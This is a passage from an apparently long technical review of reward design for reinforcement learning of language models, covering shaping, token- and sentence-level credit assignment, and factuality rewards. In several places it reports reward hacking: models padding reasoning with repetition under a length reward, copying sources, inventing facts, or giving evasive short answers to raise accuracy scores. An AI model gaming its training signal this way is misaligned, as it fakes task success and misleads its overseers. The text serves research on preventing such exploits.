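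The experiment on toxic language by Wu and colleagues found a larger effect. Their scorer was Perspective, a widely used classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. One version of the training gave a single final reward of 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other paid, after each sentence, the toxicity of the text before that sentence minus the toxicity after it. Those payments add up to the toxicity of the empty text minus that of the finished one. The two totals therefore differ only by a constant, which makes this a test of timing with the goal held fixed. (Their per-sentence rewards for factual errors in long answers have no such cancellation.)

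Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, a model from 2019, with PPO and averaged the results of three runs. For each prompt, they sampled four continuations and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. The average of these scores was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the final reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards. The text was also more fluent with the sentence rewards. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts it, was 9.77, compared with 11.75 with the final reward. The sentence rewards also reduced toxicity faster during training, but they required more calls to the classifier.

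Wu and colleagues suggest that the sentence-level rewards help by showing where the toxic content is. But no output was longer than 48 tokens, so each text had room for only a few sentences. They also used a smaller network for the value model than for the policy because they were short of memory. With a better value model, the advantage of early rewards might have been smaller.

### What the guarantee leaves open

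The two versions of the toxicity reward have the same optimal policy, yet the trained models behaved differently. The theorem applies to the optimal policy, but a real training run stops short of it. Shaping can make the policy that training does reach better or worse.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why. He compares two learners that keep a table of estimated values for each action in each state. One gets shaping rewards, while the other gets none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry for state $s$. Given the same experiences, both tables change by the same amount at every update. If the learners also choose actions by comparing the values within a state, as nearly all such learners do, they behave identically, so shaping is equivalent to an initial guess about which states are valuable.

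Poor initial values can make learning much slower. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that when a learner has to find a goal, initial values that are too low may make the time to reach it even once exponential in the number of states and actions. In environments without randomness, values that are too high keep that time polynomial. The equivalence covers methods that learn such values, so it does not apply directly to GRPO, which learns none. A pretrained language model also starts from a far better position than an empty table. Even so, a misleading potential can slow down the search for the best text, although it does not change which text is best.

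### When shaping makes no difference

For policy-gradient methods, the potential acts as a baseline. With no discount, the payments from step $t$ onward add up to

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = -\Phi(s_t)$$

The return for token $t$ therefore falls by $\Phi(s_t)$, which does not depend on the token chosen, so the average update stays the same. The potential reduces noise in the update if it predicts the final score well, and adds noise if it predicts the score badly.

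PPO already has a value model for this purpose. If the values are exact, shaping lowers each one by $\Phi$, which cancels the added reward in every advantage. So shaping can help only by making up for errors in the value model or by making the remaining values easier to learn.

These added rewards have no benefit under standard GRPO. Each draft gets the same extra total, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and subtracting the group's average removes it. In the padding example, A and B would each have the same advantage as without the added rewards. The rewards can help only if the training program gives different parts of a draft different credit.

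The added rewards cancel only if each paragraph's credit includes the added rewards that come after it as well as its own. If a program credited each paragraph only with its own added reward, every paragraph in the padding example would receive +0.1, including the useless ones, and the end marker would receive the entire negative reward. The update would then make padding more likely and ending less likely.

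Crediting a step with only its own added reward is sound in one case, when the potential is the current model's expected final score. The change in potential is then the step's advantage, as in the story whose expected score fell from 0.6 to 0.4.

Normalization can also stop the added rewards from canceling out. For example, one draft might receive added rewards of +0.1, +0.1 and −0.2, and another +0.3, +0.2 and −0.5. Both sets add up to zero. If the program normalizes each position separately, subtracting the mean across the two drafts and dividing by the standard deviation, the first draft's rewards become −1, −1 and +1, and the second's become +1, +1 and −1. The totals are now −1 and +1, so the second draft is ahead only because its potential rose higher before the end. It is safer to add up the later rewards first and then normalize, with one scale for the whole group.

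### Finding a good potential

The ideal potential is the expected final score. Klassen notes that if $\Phi$ equals the optimal value of every state, all optimal values in the shaped problem become zero and learning is easy. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes how this would apply to a mathematical proof, with positive rewards while the steps are valid, a negative reward at the first error and zero reward afterward. Since the true values are unavailable, the paper treats this only as a model of good credit assignment.

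One can estimate the expected score by having the model finish the text several times from the same point and averaging the results. Singh, Chen and colleagues did this for mathematics problems in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026). They cut each solution at five places, sampled four continuations from each cut, and credited each segment with the change in the estimated chance of success. After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained with GRPO on the final answer alone. But the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, the model trained with segment rewards received 50 updates, compared with 584 for plain GRPO, and was 14.3 points less accurate. With the same training time, it was 7.8 points less accurate.

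Long documents would require even more compute. Generating four continuations from each of the nine breaks in a ten-paragraph report would produce about 18 extra reports' worth of text for every report the model trains on, and a judge would have to score the 36 additional endings. Any noise in the judge's scores would make the estimated changes less accurate, and those changes may be small for a single paragraph.

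A designer can instead write a potential by hand or ask a judge to score the unfinished text. Partial scores made sense in the two early experiments, because half a translation can be compared with a reference and half a comment can already be toxic. Half a story is harder to score, because an unexplained event on the second page may be a mistake or the setup for the ending. A judge that marks down loose ends will give a well-built mystery a low potential until its last scene. The final shaping reward makes up for those low scores, so the finished mystery doesn't lose out, but the intermediate rewards would still guide the model poorly. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) make the more general point, in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, that people may find it difficult or impossible to express advice as a potential.

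Potential-based shaping leaves the best text unchanged even when the potential is wrong, so a method doesn't have to give up this guarantee when the true potential is unknown. It loses only the assurance that shaping will speed up learning. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says that many methods do give up the guarantee, because the true potentials are unknown in complex environments and exact potential-based shaping is therefore rarely practical.

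A potential that is learned during training, and so changes over time, can still leave the best text unchanged, but the value added on entering a state must be the same value subtracted on leaving it. If a noisy judge scores the same half-finished report twice, once on entering and once on leaving, the two scores may not cancel. Scoring the report once and storing the result avoids this.

Behboudian and colleagues found a subtler fault in a published method that learned a potential from arbitrary advice. Its inventors had claimed that the method would preserve the optimal policy if the potential started at zero, but bad advice could still change that policy. A correction restored the guarantee, but good advice then no longer sped up learning. Behboudian and colleagues instead let the advice directly influence the learner's choices and reduced that influence to zero during training. In their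 small test problems, this sped up learning when the advice was good and still led to the optimal policy when it was misleading. A designer could similarly fade out a paragraph bonus, although a language model that had learned to pad would need enough further training on the final score to stop.

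## Rewards on single words

The smallest unit of text that a designer can reward is a single token. Some word-level methods take a finished text's score and spread it over the words. Others change the goal by adding a criterion, for example by rewarding phrases that a critic rates highly or penalizing words that repeat earlier text. Spreading a score doesn't change the goal, but it can still reinforce the wrong words, because the program has to estimate which words contributed to the score.

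### Spreading a score by attention

A reward model reads the whole text and produces its score at the last token. On the way it computes attention weights, which set how much each token contributes to the model's internal summary at that last position. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use these weights to divide the score. They take the weights from the model's last layer, average them over the layer's parallel attention heads, drop those that fall on the prompt, and rescale the rest to sum to one. If $\alpha_t$ is token $t$'s share and $R$ is the score, the token receives

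$$w\,\alpha_t R$$

and the last token also receives the remaining $(1-w)R$. With $w = 1$, a token that has 5% of the attention in a text scoring 8 gets 0.4. The reward model computes the attention anyway, so the method costs almost nothing.

Chan and colleagues compared it with giving a single reward at the end and with splitting the reward equally among all tokens. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, a 6-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions. The table gives the average reward during training.

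| Task | Final reward only | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

A judge model preferred dialogue answers from the model trained with attention shares to those from the model trained with a final reward 69% of the time. But equal shares, which contain no information about which words matter, achieved most of the gain in reward on the dialogue task. This is probably because of how PPO computes advantages. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a common setting, a reward that arrives 150 tokens later has a weight of about 0.0005, so the advantages of early tokens depend almost entirely on the value model's predictions. Spreading the score places some reward close to every token. Consistent with this, Chan and colleagues found that the value model's errors were much smaller with attention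 shares.

Chan and colleagues also varied the required length of the film reviews, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. As the reviews got longer, training on a final reward became less stable and more runs failed. Every method that spread the reward across the tokens stayed stable, including the one that gave each token an equal share. The test shows that training on a final reward is fragile at these lengths, but it might still work with other settings, which Chan and colleagues did not search for.

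### Shares that add up and still mislead

Since the shares sum to one, every finished text still earns its original score as long as training does not discount later rewards, so the same text is still the best. Chan and colleagues prove this by treating the method as potential-based shaping. However, their potential is the final score multiplied by the attention on the words so far, and when the policy samples its words, neither number is fixed until the text is finished.

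When PPO assigns credit to a token, it ignores the rewards on earlier tokens. This is harmless only if later text cannot change those rewards, but here the reward for an early word depends on how the text ends.

Suppose the next word in a review can be A, which leads to a text that scores 10, or B, which leads to one that scores 12. A and the words after it receive 60% of the attention in the first text, while B and the words after it receive 40% in the second. If the program spreads the whole score over the words by attention, A gets a return of 6 and B gets 4.8, so the update favors the worse text. Subtracting a baseline doesn't help, because both words follow the same unfinished review and so have the same baseline. If the program spreads only half the score and leaves the rest at the end, the returns are 8 and 8.4, and the update favors B. How often such reversals happen in real training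 is unknown. In the film-review task, reward rose steadily as Chan and colleagues spread more of the score, so reversals can't have done much damage there.

Another weakness, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge, is that attention weights are never negative, so every word's reward has the same sign as the score. A clumsy phrase in a text with a positive score gets a positive reward, and that reward is large if the phrase has large attention weights.

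### Attribution by removing words

A program can instead estimate a word's contribution by removing it and scoring what is left. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, do this with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the members of a team. The members here are the $N$ pieces of a text. Let $v(S)$ be the reward model's score when only the pieces in set $S$ are present and blanks fill the other positions. Piece $i$ then receives

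$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

which is the average change in the score when piece $i$ joins, taken over every order in which the pieces could be added. The values sum to the score of the full text, and they can be negative.

A reward model might give "not" alone −1, "boring" alone −6 and "not boring" 3. Adding "not" first changes the score by −1, and adding it after "boring" changes the score by +9, so its value is the average, 4. Adding "boring" changes the score by −6 if it comes first and by +4 if it comes second, so its value is −1. The values sum to 3, as they should, but the policy gets a small penalty for "boring" even though the word was part of the praise.

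An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of the pieces, or about a million scores for 20 pieces. The method therefore groups tokens into grammatical phrases or whole sentences, and uses an approximation that treats distant groups as single blocks. In one film review with a score of about 10, the word "moving" received 4.0 and the phrase "disturbing to sit through" received negative values. When the reward for the same review was spread by attention, much of it went to the final full stop, where the reward model computes its score. In such cases, spreading the reward by attention is close to giving a single reward at the end.

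On held-out prompts, the Shapley rewards scored higher than a single final reward in all three tasks: 9.27 against 6.86 for film reviews, 4.35 against 1.60 for summaries, and 7.31 against 6.93 for instructions. A judge model chose the resulting summaries 61% of the time and the instruction answers 56% of the time. Equal shares scored lower than a final reward on instructions (6.17 against 6.93), although Chan and colleagues found the opposite with a policy and reward model of the same sizes and families. They averaged the reward over training, whereas the *SCAR* experiments measured it afterward, so equal shares may speed up learning without improving the final model.

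Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, criticizes earlier methods for scoring partial texts, which reward models aren't trained on. Zhang, who co-wrote *SCAR*, presents the Shapley method as a solution, but it also scores incomplete texts, with blanks in place of the missing pieces. The problem probably gets worse as texts get longer. If the program removes the paragraph that defines a term, the reward model has to score a report that uses the term without explaining it.

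*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two standard explanation tools, SHAP and LIME. Each masks different words, records how the score changes and fits a linear model with one coefficient per word. Koo and colleagues then pass the coefficients through a softmax, which turns them into positive shares that sum to one. This discards the signs and can nearly reverse the credit. Suppose a text scores −4, and its three words have coefficients of +1, −2 and −3. The softmax gives them shares of about 94%, 5% and 2%. The rewards still add up to −4, but the one word that helped receives −3.7, while the word that did the most harm receives −0.07.

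Their results were mixed. The table shows how often a judge preferred each trained model's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning, on two sets of training prompts.

| Reward | Helpfulness prompts | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 48.7% | 57.6% |
| Attention | 51.4% | 61.4% |
| SHAP | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| LIME | 54.4% | 59.2% |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned mixture | 56.3% | 64.8% |

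An automatic search over 25 short training runs chose the weights in the mixture. Adding attention as a third component lowered both results, to 51.0% and 59.6%. This should not happen if the search finds the best weights, since it could have given attention a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues also say that such attributions often fail to match what people consider relevant in a text. *RED* (2024) tests another way of redistributing the score and reports consistent gains over sparse rewards on question answering and summarization.

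### A teacher's probabilities as rewards

Word-by-word guidance can also come from a stronger model. In on-policy distillation, the policy (the student) writes a text, and the program looks up the probability that the stronger model (the teacher) would have given each token. The reward for a token is

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The reward in on-policy distillation has the same form as the drift penalty, with the teacher in place of the frozen starting model. If the student gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward is about −3.9. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is about 0.18. Ordinary distillation trains the student on the teacher's texts, which seldom contain the student's typical mistakes. On-policy distillation uses the student's own texts, so it also trains the student in what to write after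 a mistake.

Nobody has to write criteria or divide up a score, and the teacher can score unfinished texts because it was trained to predict their next word. Padding doesn't raise the expected reward either. Averaged over the student's possible choices, the reward for each token is minus the KL divergence between student and teacher, which is at most zero and equals zero only when the two models agree.

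However, the student is now trained to agree with the teacher, so the ideal student is a copy that reproduces the teacher's factual errors, usual phrases and typical length. If the teacher learned to pad from a flawed reward, the student will learn it too, although no term in its own reward measures length. An apt but unusual word lowers the student's reward whenever the teacher gives that word a low probability, which is a particular concern for fiction. The teacher is also least reliable on texts unlike its training data, and the student may write many of these early in training. Language models also tend to predict that a passage which has already repeated several times will repeat again, so the teacher may give the first repetition a low probability and the tenth a high one.

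### A critic that marks phrases

A critic model adds a criterion that designers write themselves. In the 2024 sentiment experiment by Cao and colleagues, described earlier, a second language model supplied the rewards for individual phrases. Its prompt contained a description of the task, three worked examples, the policy's text and, optionally, the final reward. The critic picked out good and bad phrases, and every token in them received +1 or −1. The program multiplied these rewards by a weight of 0.2 for sentiment, 0.5 for toxicity and 0.1 for summaries, then added them to the final reward.

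These rewards do not sum to a fixed total. In the paper's example, a review praises a film's visuals in two words, faults its story in three and gets a final reward of −2. The critic's rewards add up to −1, or −0.2 after weighting. Ten more words of praise would add 2 after weighting and cancel the final penalty, even if they did not change the classifier's final reward. Because the critic's reward is per token, a long compliment also gets a larger total reward than a short one.

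In the experiments the model doesn't seem to have exploited this, and the critic helped. In the toxicity test, Cao and colleagues sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation was 2.6% after training on the final reward alone and 0.8% with the critic. In a control run, random tokens received the extra rewards at about the same rate, and the model learned no faster than it did without them. The benefit in this task therefore came from marking the right words, whereas in the dialogue test by Chan and colleagues, splitting the reward equally had worked nearly as well as splitting it in an informed way. The critic also kept its advantage over training on the final reward alone when both used the same amount of computation.

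The summarization results are harder to interpret. Five human raters scored 200 summaries and rated those from the model trained with the critic higher on coverage, coherence and especially factual accuracy. The critic also raised the reward model's score from 3.25 to 3.88, but ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, fell from 30.8 to 29.3. Those two scores alone would fit reward hacking, since the model was trained on the one that improved. The human ratings are better evidence because ROUGE is a weak guide to what readers like. It is less clear whether a critic would work as well on long text. The critic stays fixed during training, and Cao and colleagues expect its task to become harder as the policy's writing improves.

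### A length reward and the padding it caused

The clearest example of a model exploiting an added reward, and of a word-level fix, comes from mathematics. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 7,500 problems. The models write out their reasoning before answering. When the only reward was 1 for a correct answer, the reasoning grew until it exceeded the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy collapsed.

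To control the length, Yeo and colleagues designed a "cosine reward", paid once at the end. For a solution of length $L$, it is

$$R(L) = r_L + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_L)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

where $r_0$ is the reward at length zero and $r_L$ the reward near the limit. (The formula in their appendix has these two ends reversed, contrary to their definitions.) Correct and wrong answers have separate values. Short correct solutions earn more than long ones, to discourage waste, while short wrong solutions lose more than long ones, to encourage the model to keep thinking when it is stuck. A solution that reaches the limit gets a separate penalty. This reward made length and accuracy more stable and improved results on several benchmarks.

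It also rewarded padding. In one setting that Yeo and colleagues tested, a correct answer earns between 5 and 6 points and a wrong one between −10 and 0. A wrong solution that uses a quarter of the available length gets about −8.5, and one that uses three-quarters gets about −1.5, so the model can gain about 7 points on a problem it cannot solve just by writing more. With enough training, the model started to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. It also tried fewer different approaches, judging by how often it wrote "alternatively,".

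The fix was a penalty on repeated n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive tokens. When an n-gram appears again in a solution, each token in the repeated copy, but not in the original, receives a fixed penalty. Yeo and colleagues found that the penalty worked better when applied to the repeated tokens than when deducted once from the whole solution's reward. It shortened the reasoning and improved accuracy. The penalty still worked against the cosine reward, which favored length more strongly when the model got few answers right, so the penalty then had to be stronger.

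### A separate discount for each reward

A penalty for repetition concerns the words just written, but a correct answer may depend on a choice made thousands of tokens earlier. Yeo and colleagues therefore gave each reward its own discount factor $\gamma_m$ in PPO's advantage:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{L} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \gamma_m^{\,l}\, r_{m,t+l} - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_{m,t+l}$ is the reward of type $m$ that arrives $l$ tokens after token $t$, and $\lambda$ is 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 100 tokens ahead is weighted at 37% and one 500 tokens ahead at less than 1%, so the penalty mostly affects tokens near the repetition. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy (%) on two mathematics tests, a set of science and engineering problems, and a general reasoning test.

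| Factor for correctness | Factor for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

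Slightly discounting the repetition penalty gave the best result on three of the four tests, 0.3 to 2.3 points above the run with no discounting. Discounting correctness did far more harm, and a discount factor of 0.99 left the model worse on every test than it was before reinforcement learning.

With a low discount factor for the correctness reward, the model quickly gave up on any approach that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer, and "alternatively," became more frequent. Yeo and colleagues suggest that only the tokens shortly before a correct answer were getting credit, so the steps that led up to it were undervalued. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since a token 4,000 places before the answer gets about 2% of the reward when the factor is 0.999 and practically none when it is 0.99. Rewarding "alternatively," directly would be a mistake, because its frequency fell when the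 model padded its output but rose when it gave up too early.

### A second trial of the repetition penalty

Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025), in *HAPO*, tried a similar penalty and found that it lowered accuracy. Their method trains small models to solve mathematics problems concisely by rewarding correct solutions that are shorter than any the model has found before. In an additional experiment, they reduced the reward by the fraction of a solution's tokens that lay in repeated three-token sequences.

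| Test | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with it | Average tokens without | Average tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.1% | 73.6% | 661 | 404 |
| MATH-500 | 81.1% | 73.1% | 2,978 | 2,782 |
| AIME 2024 | 26.6% | 17.7% | 8,171 | 6,996 |

Huang and colleagues suspect that the penalty was too strong, and that longer sequences and a smaller weight might work better. Three tokens is a short window for mathematics, where a sound solution repeats the same expression from line to line. Their penalty also differs from the one that worked for Yeo and colleagues. It is deducted once from the whole solution, and because they trained with GRPO, it lowers the reward for every token, including those in useful steps. Their training also already favored short solutions, and their model had less padding to remove. The result is more a reason for care with the weight and placement of a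 repetition penalty than a failed replication.

Both studies use reasoning texts, not essays or stories. Each problem has a known answer, so a model that pads or cuts too much soon loses reward for correctness. Essays have no such check, and repetition in them is often legitimate. A rule against repeated three-word sequences would penalize an article about the European Central Bank each time it repeated the bank's name.

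## Rewards on sentences and factual claims

A sentence is usually the smallest piece of text that a scorer can judge true or false, which makes it easier to reward than a single word. Wu and colleagues established this approach in 2023 by training a model with separate scores for relevance, accuracy and completeness. Some later researchers have trained reward models to score each sentence using only human comparisons of whole texts. Others split an answer into factual claims and check each one against sources. Checking claims can make answers more accurate, but models have learned to raise these scores by writing very little, adding unrequested true statements, or copying.

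### Three scorers for long answers

Wu and colleagues had the model answer an ambiguous factual question using a few Wikipedia passages. For example, a question about who sang a song has several answers if several singers recorded it. The human-written answers averaged 65 words, so "long" here means a paragraph.

Wu and colleagues first trained T5-large, an older language model, on 1,000 of these answers. Crowd workers then marked errors in the model's answers to other questions. Two workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. But they agreed on whether a sub-sentence (the text between commas or semicolons) was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent 83% of the time, on whether a sentence contained a wrong or unverifiable fact 92% of the time, and on whether a whole answer was missing information 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues used these results to choose the unit of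 text for each scorer.

The relevance scorer gives a sub-sentence +1 if it finds no error and −1 if it finds one. The accuracy scorer does the same for each sentence, and the completeness scorer gives the finished answer a single number. With the weights that Wu and colleagues chose, the total reward, leaving out the drift penalty, is

$$R(y) = 0.3\sum_{j} r^{\text{rel}}_j + 0.5\sum_{i} r^{\text{fact}}_i + 0.3\, r^{\text{comp}}$$

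Suppose an answer has three sentences, one false, and five sub-sentences, one irrelevant. Its total reward is 0.5 for accuracy, plus 0.9 for relevance, plus 0.3 times its completeness score.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues also had the same workers choose between pairs of answers, and trained an ordinary reward model on those preferences. On 200 test questions, workers preferred the answer from the model with three scorers in 30.5% of cases, preferred the answer from the model trained on preferences in 24.5%, and called a tie in 45%. If the two models were equally good, a gap of 61 wins to 49 would arise by chance about 30% of the time. Ratings of single qualities showed clearer differences. The model with three scorers gave the more complete answer in 19.5% of cases and the less complete one in 9.5%. It also made fewer factual errors and fewer relevance errors than the model trained on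 preferences, which made more relevance errors than it had before reinforcement learning.

The two models differed in what people had labelled, how many qualities the reward covered, and when the rewards arrived, so the experiment can't show which of these differences helped. In the test on toxic language, by contrast, only the timing changed.

The relevance scorer judged 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, and the accuracy scorer judged 77.8% of sentences correctly. The completeness scorer picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, whereas the preference model picked the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that narrow questions are easier to judge than overall quality. This is plausible, but the figures overstate how good the narrow scorers are. About 68% of the sentences used to train the accuracy scorer contained no error, so a scorer that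 always answered "no error" would be right about that often. The completeness labels came from a formula that measured overlap with a corrected answer, and a formula is probably easier to predict than a person's taste.

### Removing one scorer at a time

Wu and colleagues then repeated the training, leaving out each scorer in turn. The table gives the results on the development questions, as measured by the three scorers.

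| Rewards in training | Relevant sub-sentences | Accurate sentences | Completeness score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| No accuracy | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied large amounts of the passages, and its answers approached the 200-token limit. Completeness rose sharply because an answer that repeats most of the source omits little. The ROUGE score, which measures overlap with the human-written answers, fell from 44.3 to 38.5. Without the accuracy reward, the model answered the question directly, ignored the passages and made things up. Without the completeness reward, it wrote concise and mostly accurate answers that omitted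 relevant information.

Each reward thus stopped the model from exploiting the other two. The balance depended on the weights, which Wu and colleagues found by searching over many combinations. As the relevance weight fell from 0.4 to 0.3 to 0.2, the average test answer grew from 75 to 99 to 110 tokens, and the share of accurate sentences rose from 76% to 82% to 86%. Wu and colleagues present this as a way to suit different readers, but a designer who picks the weight badly gets a model that omits or copies too much.

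### What an extra sentence earns

The sentence scores add up, so a longer answer has more chances to collect them. In the test with all three scorers, the accuracy scorer passed 81.6% of sentences. If one more sentence has the same chance of passing, it earns on average

$$0.5 \times (0.816 - 0.184) \approx 0.32$$

This is an illustration, since Wu and colleagues did not measure how much reward an additional sentence added, and the drift penalty and the other two scores also affect the total. But the design creates an incentive to add sentences, because any sentence with more than a 50% chance of passing raises the expected accuracy reward, whether or not the answer needs it.

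The relevance reward limits this. At the recommended weights, a true but irrelevant sentence earns 0.5 for accuracy and loses 0.3 for each sub-sentence, so it gains 0.2 with one sub-sentence and loses 0.1 with two. The model is therefore still rewarded for a short, true aside. If relevance has a weight of 0.2, the same sentence needs three sub-sentences before its total reward is negative, and with no relevance reward it always gains 0.5. These totals are consistent with the lengths that Wu and colleagues observed.

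The accuracy scorer may have encouraged copying in another way. Wu and colleagues looked at 20 of its mistakes and found that many involved sentences that reworded the source. If the scorer fails reworded sentences more often than copied ones, the model earns more reward by copying.

### Sentence scores without sentence labels

Marking errors requires trained workers, whereas large collections of preferences over whole texts already exist. Two methods from 2025 use such collections to learn scores for parts of a text.

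*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang et al., 2025) starts a new segment of text wherever the entropy of a language model's next-token probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty, exceeds a fixed cutoff. For instance, "States" is easy to predict after "United", so it stays in the same segment, but the word after "States" is hard to predict and starts a new one. The reward model scores each segment, and the text's score is the average. The reward model is trained to give preferred texts higher averages than rejected ones, so nobody has to label individual segments.

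During reinforcement learning, however, the policy's reward is the sum of the segment scores, which, unlike an average, can grow with the length of the text. Yin and colleagues therefore normalize each score by the typical mean and spread of scores at the same relative position in a text, so that an average segment gets a reward of about zero. They then divide each segment's reward evenly among its tokens.

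They trained Phi3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, and tested it on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares the tested model's answers to 805 prompts with a reference model's. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Unit of reward | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.9% | 14.4% | 1,473 |
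| Whole text | 27.1% | 29.1% | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.9% | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.5% | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.8% | 26.5% | 1,940 |

Segment rewards did best. Sentence rewards produced the longest answers, and they beat a whole-text reward on raw win rate but lost to it after correction for the judge's bias toward longer answers. The "sentences" in this test also ended at commas and colons, so many were only clauses. A smaller unit is therefore not always better, and how the scores were normalized mattered as much as the unit. Without normalization, the segment method's length-controlled win rate dropped to 19.6%. Normalizing all segments with the same mean and spread gave 17.3%, so centering the scores on zero is not enough if openings and endings typically score differently.

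Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, use a separate program to find sentence boundaries. Their reward model gives a running score to the text so far, and a sentence's score is the change it causes. For sentences $c_1, \dots, c_n$ written for prompt $x$,

$$\hat r_i = r(x, c_1, \dots, c_i) - r(x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}), \qquad R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \hat r_i$$

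Qiu and colleagues learn the weights $w_i$ by attention, so that some sentences count more than others. If all the weights were equal, the running scores would cancel and leave an ordinary whole-text model. The learned weights depend on the finished text, which is also a weakness of using attention to spread a score over words.

On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, the sentence model was right 80.7% of the time and a whole-text model 78.0%. Qiu and colleagues then used each model to train a policy with 3 billion parameters. The policy trained on sentence scores won 58.5% of comparisons with the other, but only 51.4% after correcting for length, which is too close to 50% to count as a difference on 805 prompts. Giving rewards earlier seems to have helped a little in a second comparison, which used the sentence model in both runs and changed only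 the timing. Giving each weighted score at the end of its sentence beat giving their sum at the end of the text in 55.8% of cases, or 53.4% after correcting for length.

To save effort, both groups also tried scoring unfinished text with a whole-text reward model. Both got poor results, apparently because a model that has only scored complete answers scores incomplete ones badly. In Yin and colleagues' test, the length-controlled win rate fell to 14.4%, below that of the untrained model, and answers shrank to 691 characters. The policy that Qiu and colleagues trained with their sentence model beat one trained on a whole-text model's scores for unfinished text in 76.5% of comparisons.

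### The share of true claims and their number

Unlike these reward models, claim-level methods look up evidence. In VeriScore, a typical example, one language model lists the checkable claims in an answer, a search engine finds web pages about each claim, and a second model decides whether the pages support it. Let $T$ be the number of claims and $F$ the number with support. The obvious reward is the precision, $F/T$.

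If an answer contains ten claims, nine of them true, adding one with an 80% chance of being true lowers the expected share of true claims from 0.90 to about 0.89. In general, another claim raises the expected share only if its probability of being true exceeds the current share. The safest strategy is therefore to write only the claim the model is surest of, or one so vague that any source would support it.

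Rewarding the number of true claims, $F$, has the opposite effect. The additional claim adds 0.8 to the reward on average, and even a claim with a 10% chance of being true adds 0.1. A model that follows this incentive keeps writing and includes every guess. Neither reward depends on whether a claim answers the question.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model reduced its errors during training by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. One attempted remedy gave extra reward when a judge found an answer more informative than the original model's. The answers stayed short, possibly because the judge kept preferring shorter, more accurate answers despite instructions to ignore accuracy. Another remedy, rewarding the number of claims relative to the original answer, produced longer answers but increased the risk of false statements.

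Other designs put both aims into one formula. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) uses a weighted harmonic mean of recall, the share of required content an answer covers, and precision, the share of its units that are both correct and necessary. With equal weights, an answer with perfect precision but a recall of 0.1 scores 0.18, while one with 0.5 on both scores 0.5. Counting only necessary units also removes the credit for true but unnecessary statements, but it requires a judge that can tell which units are necessary. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks answers against a list of facts prepared before training. It adds a general quality reward and a length penalty to discourage redundant text.

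### Paying for detail and relevance

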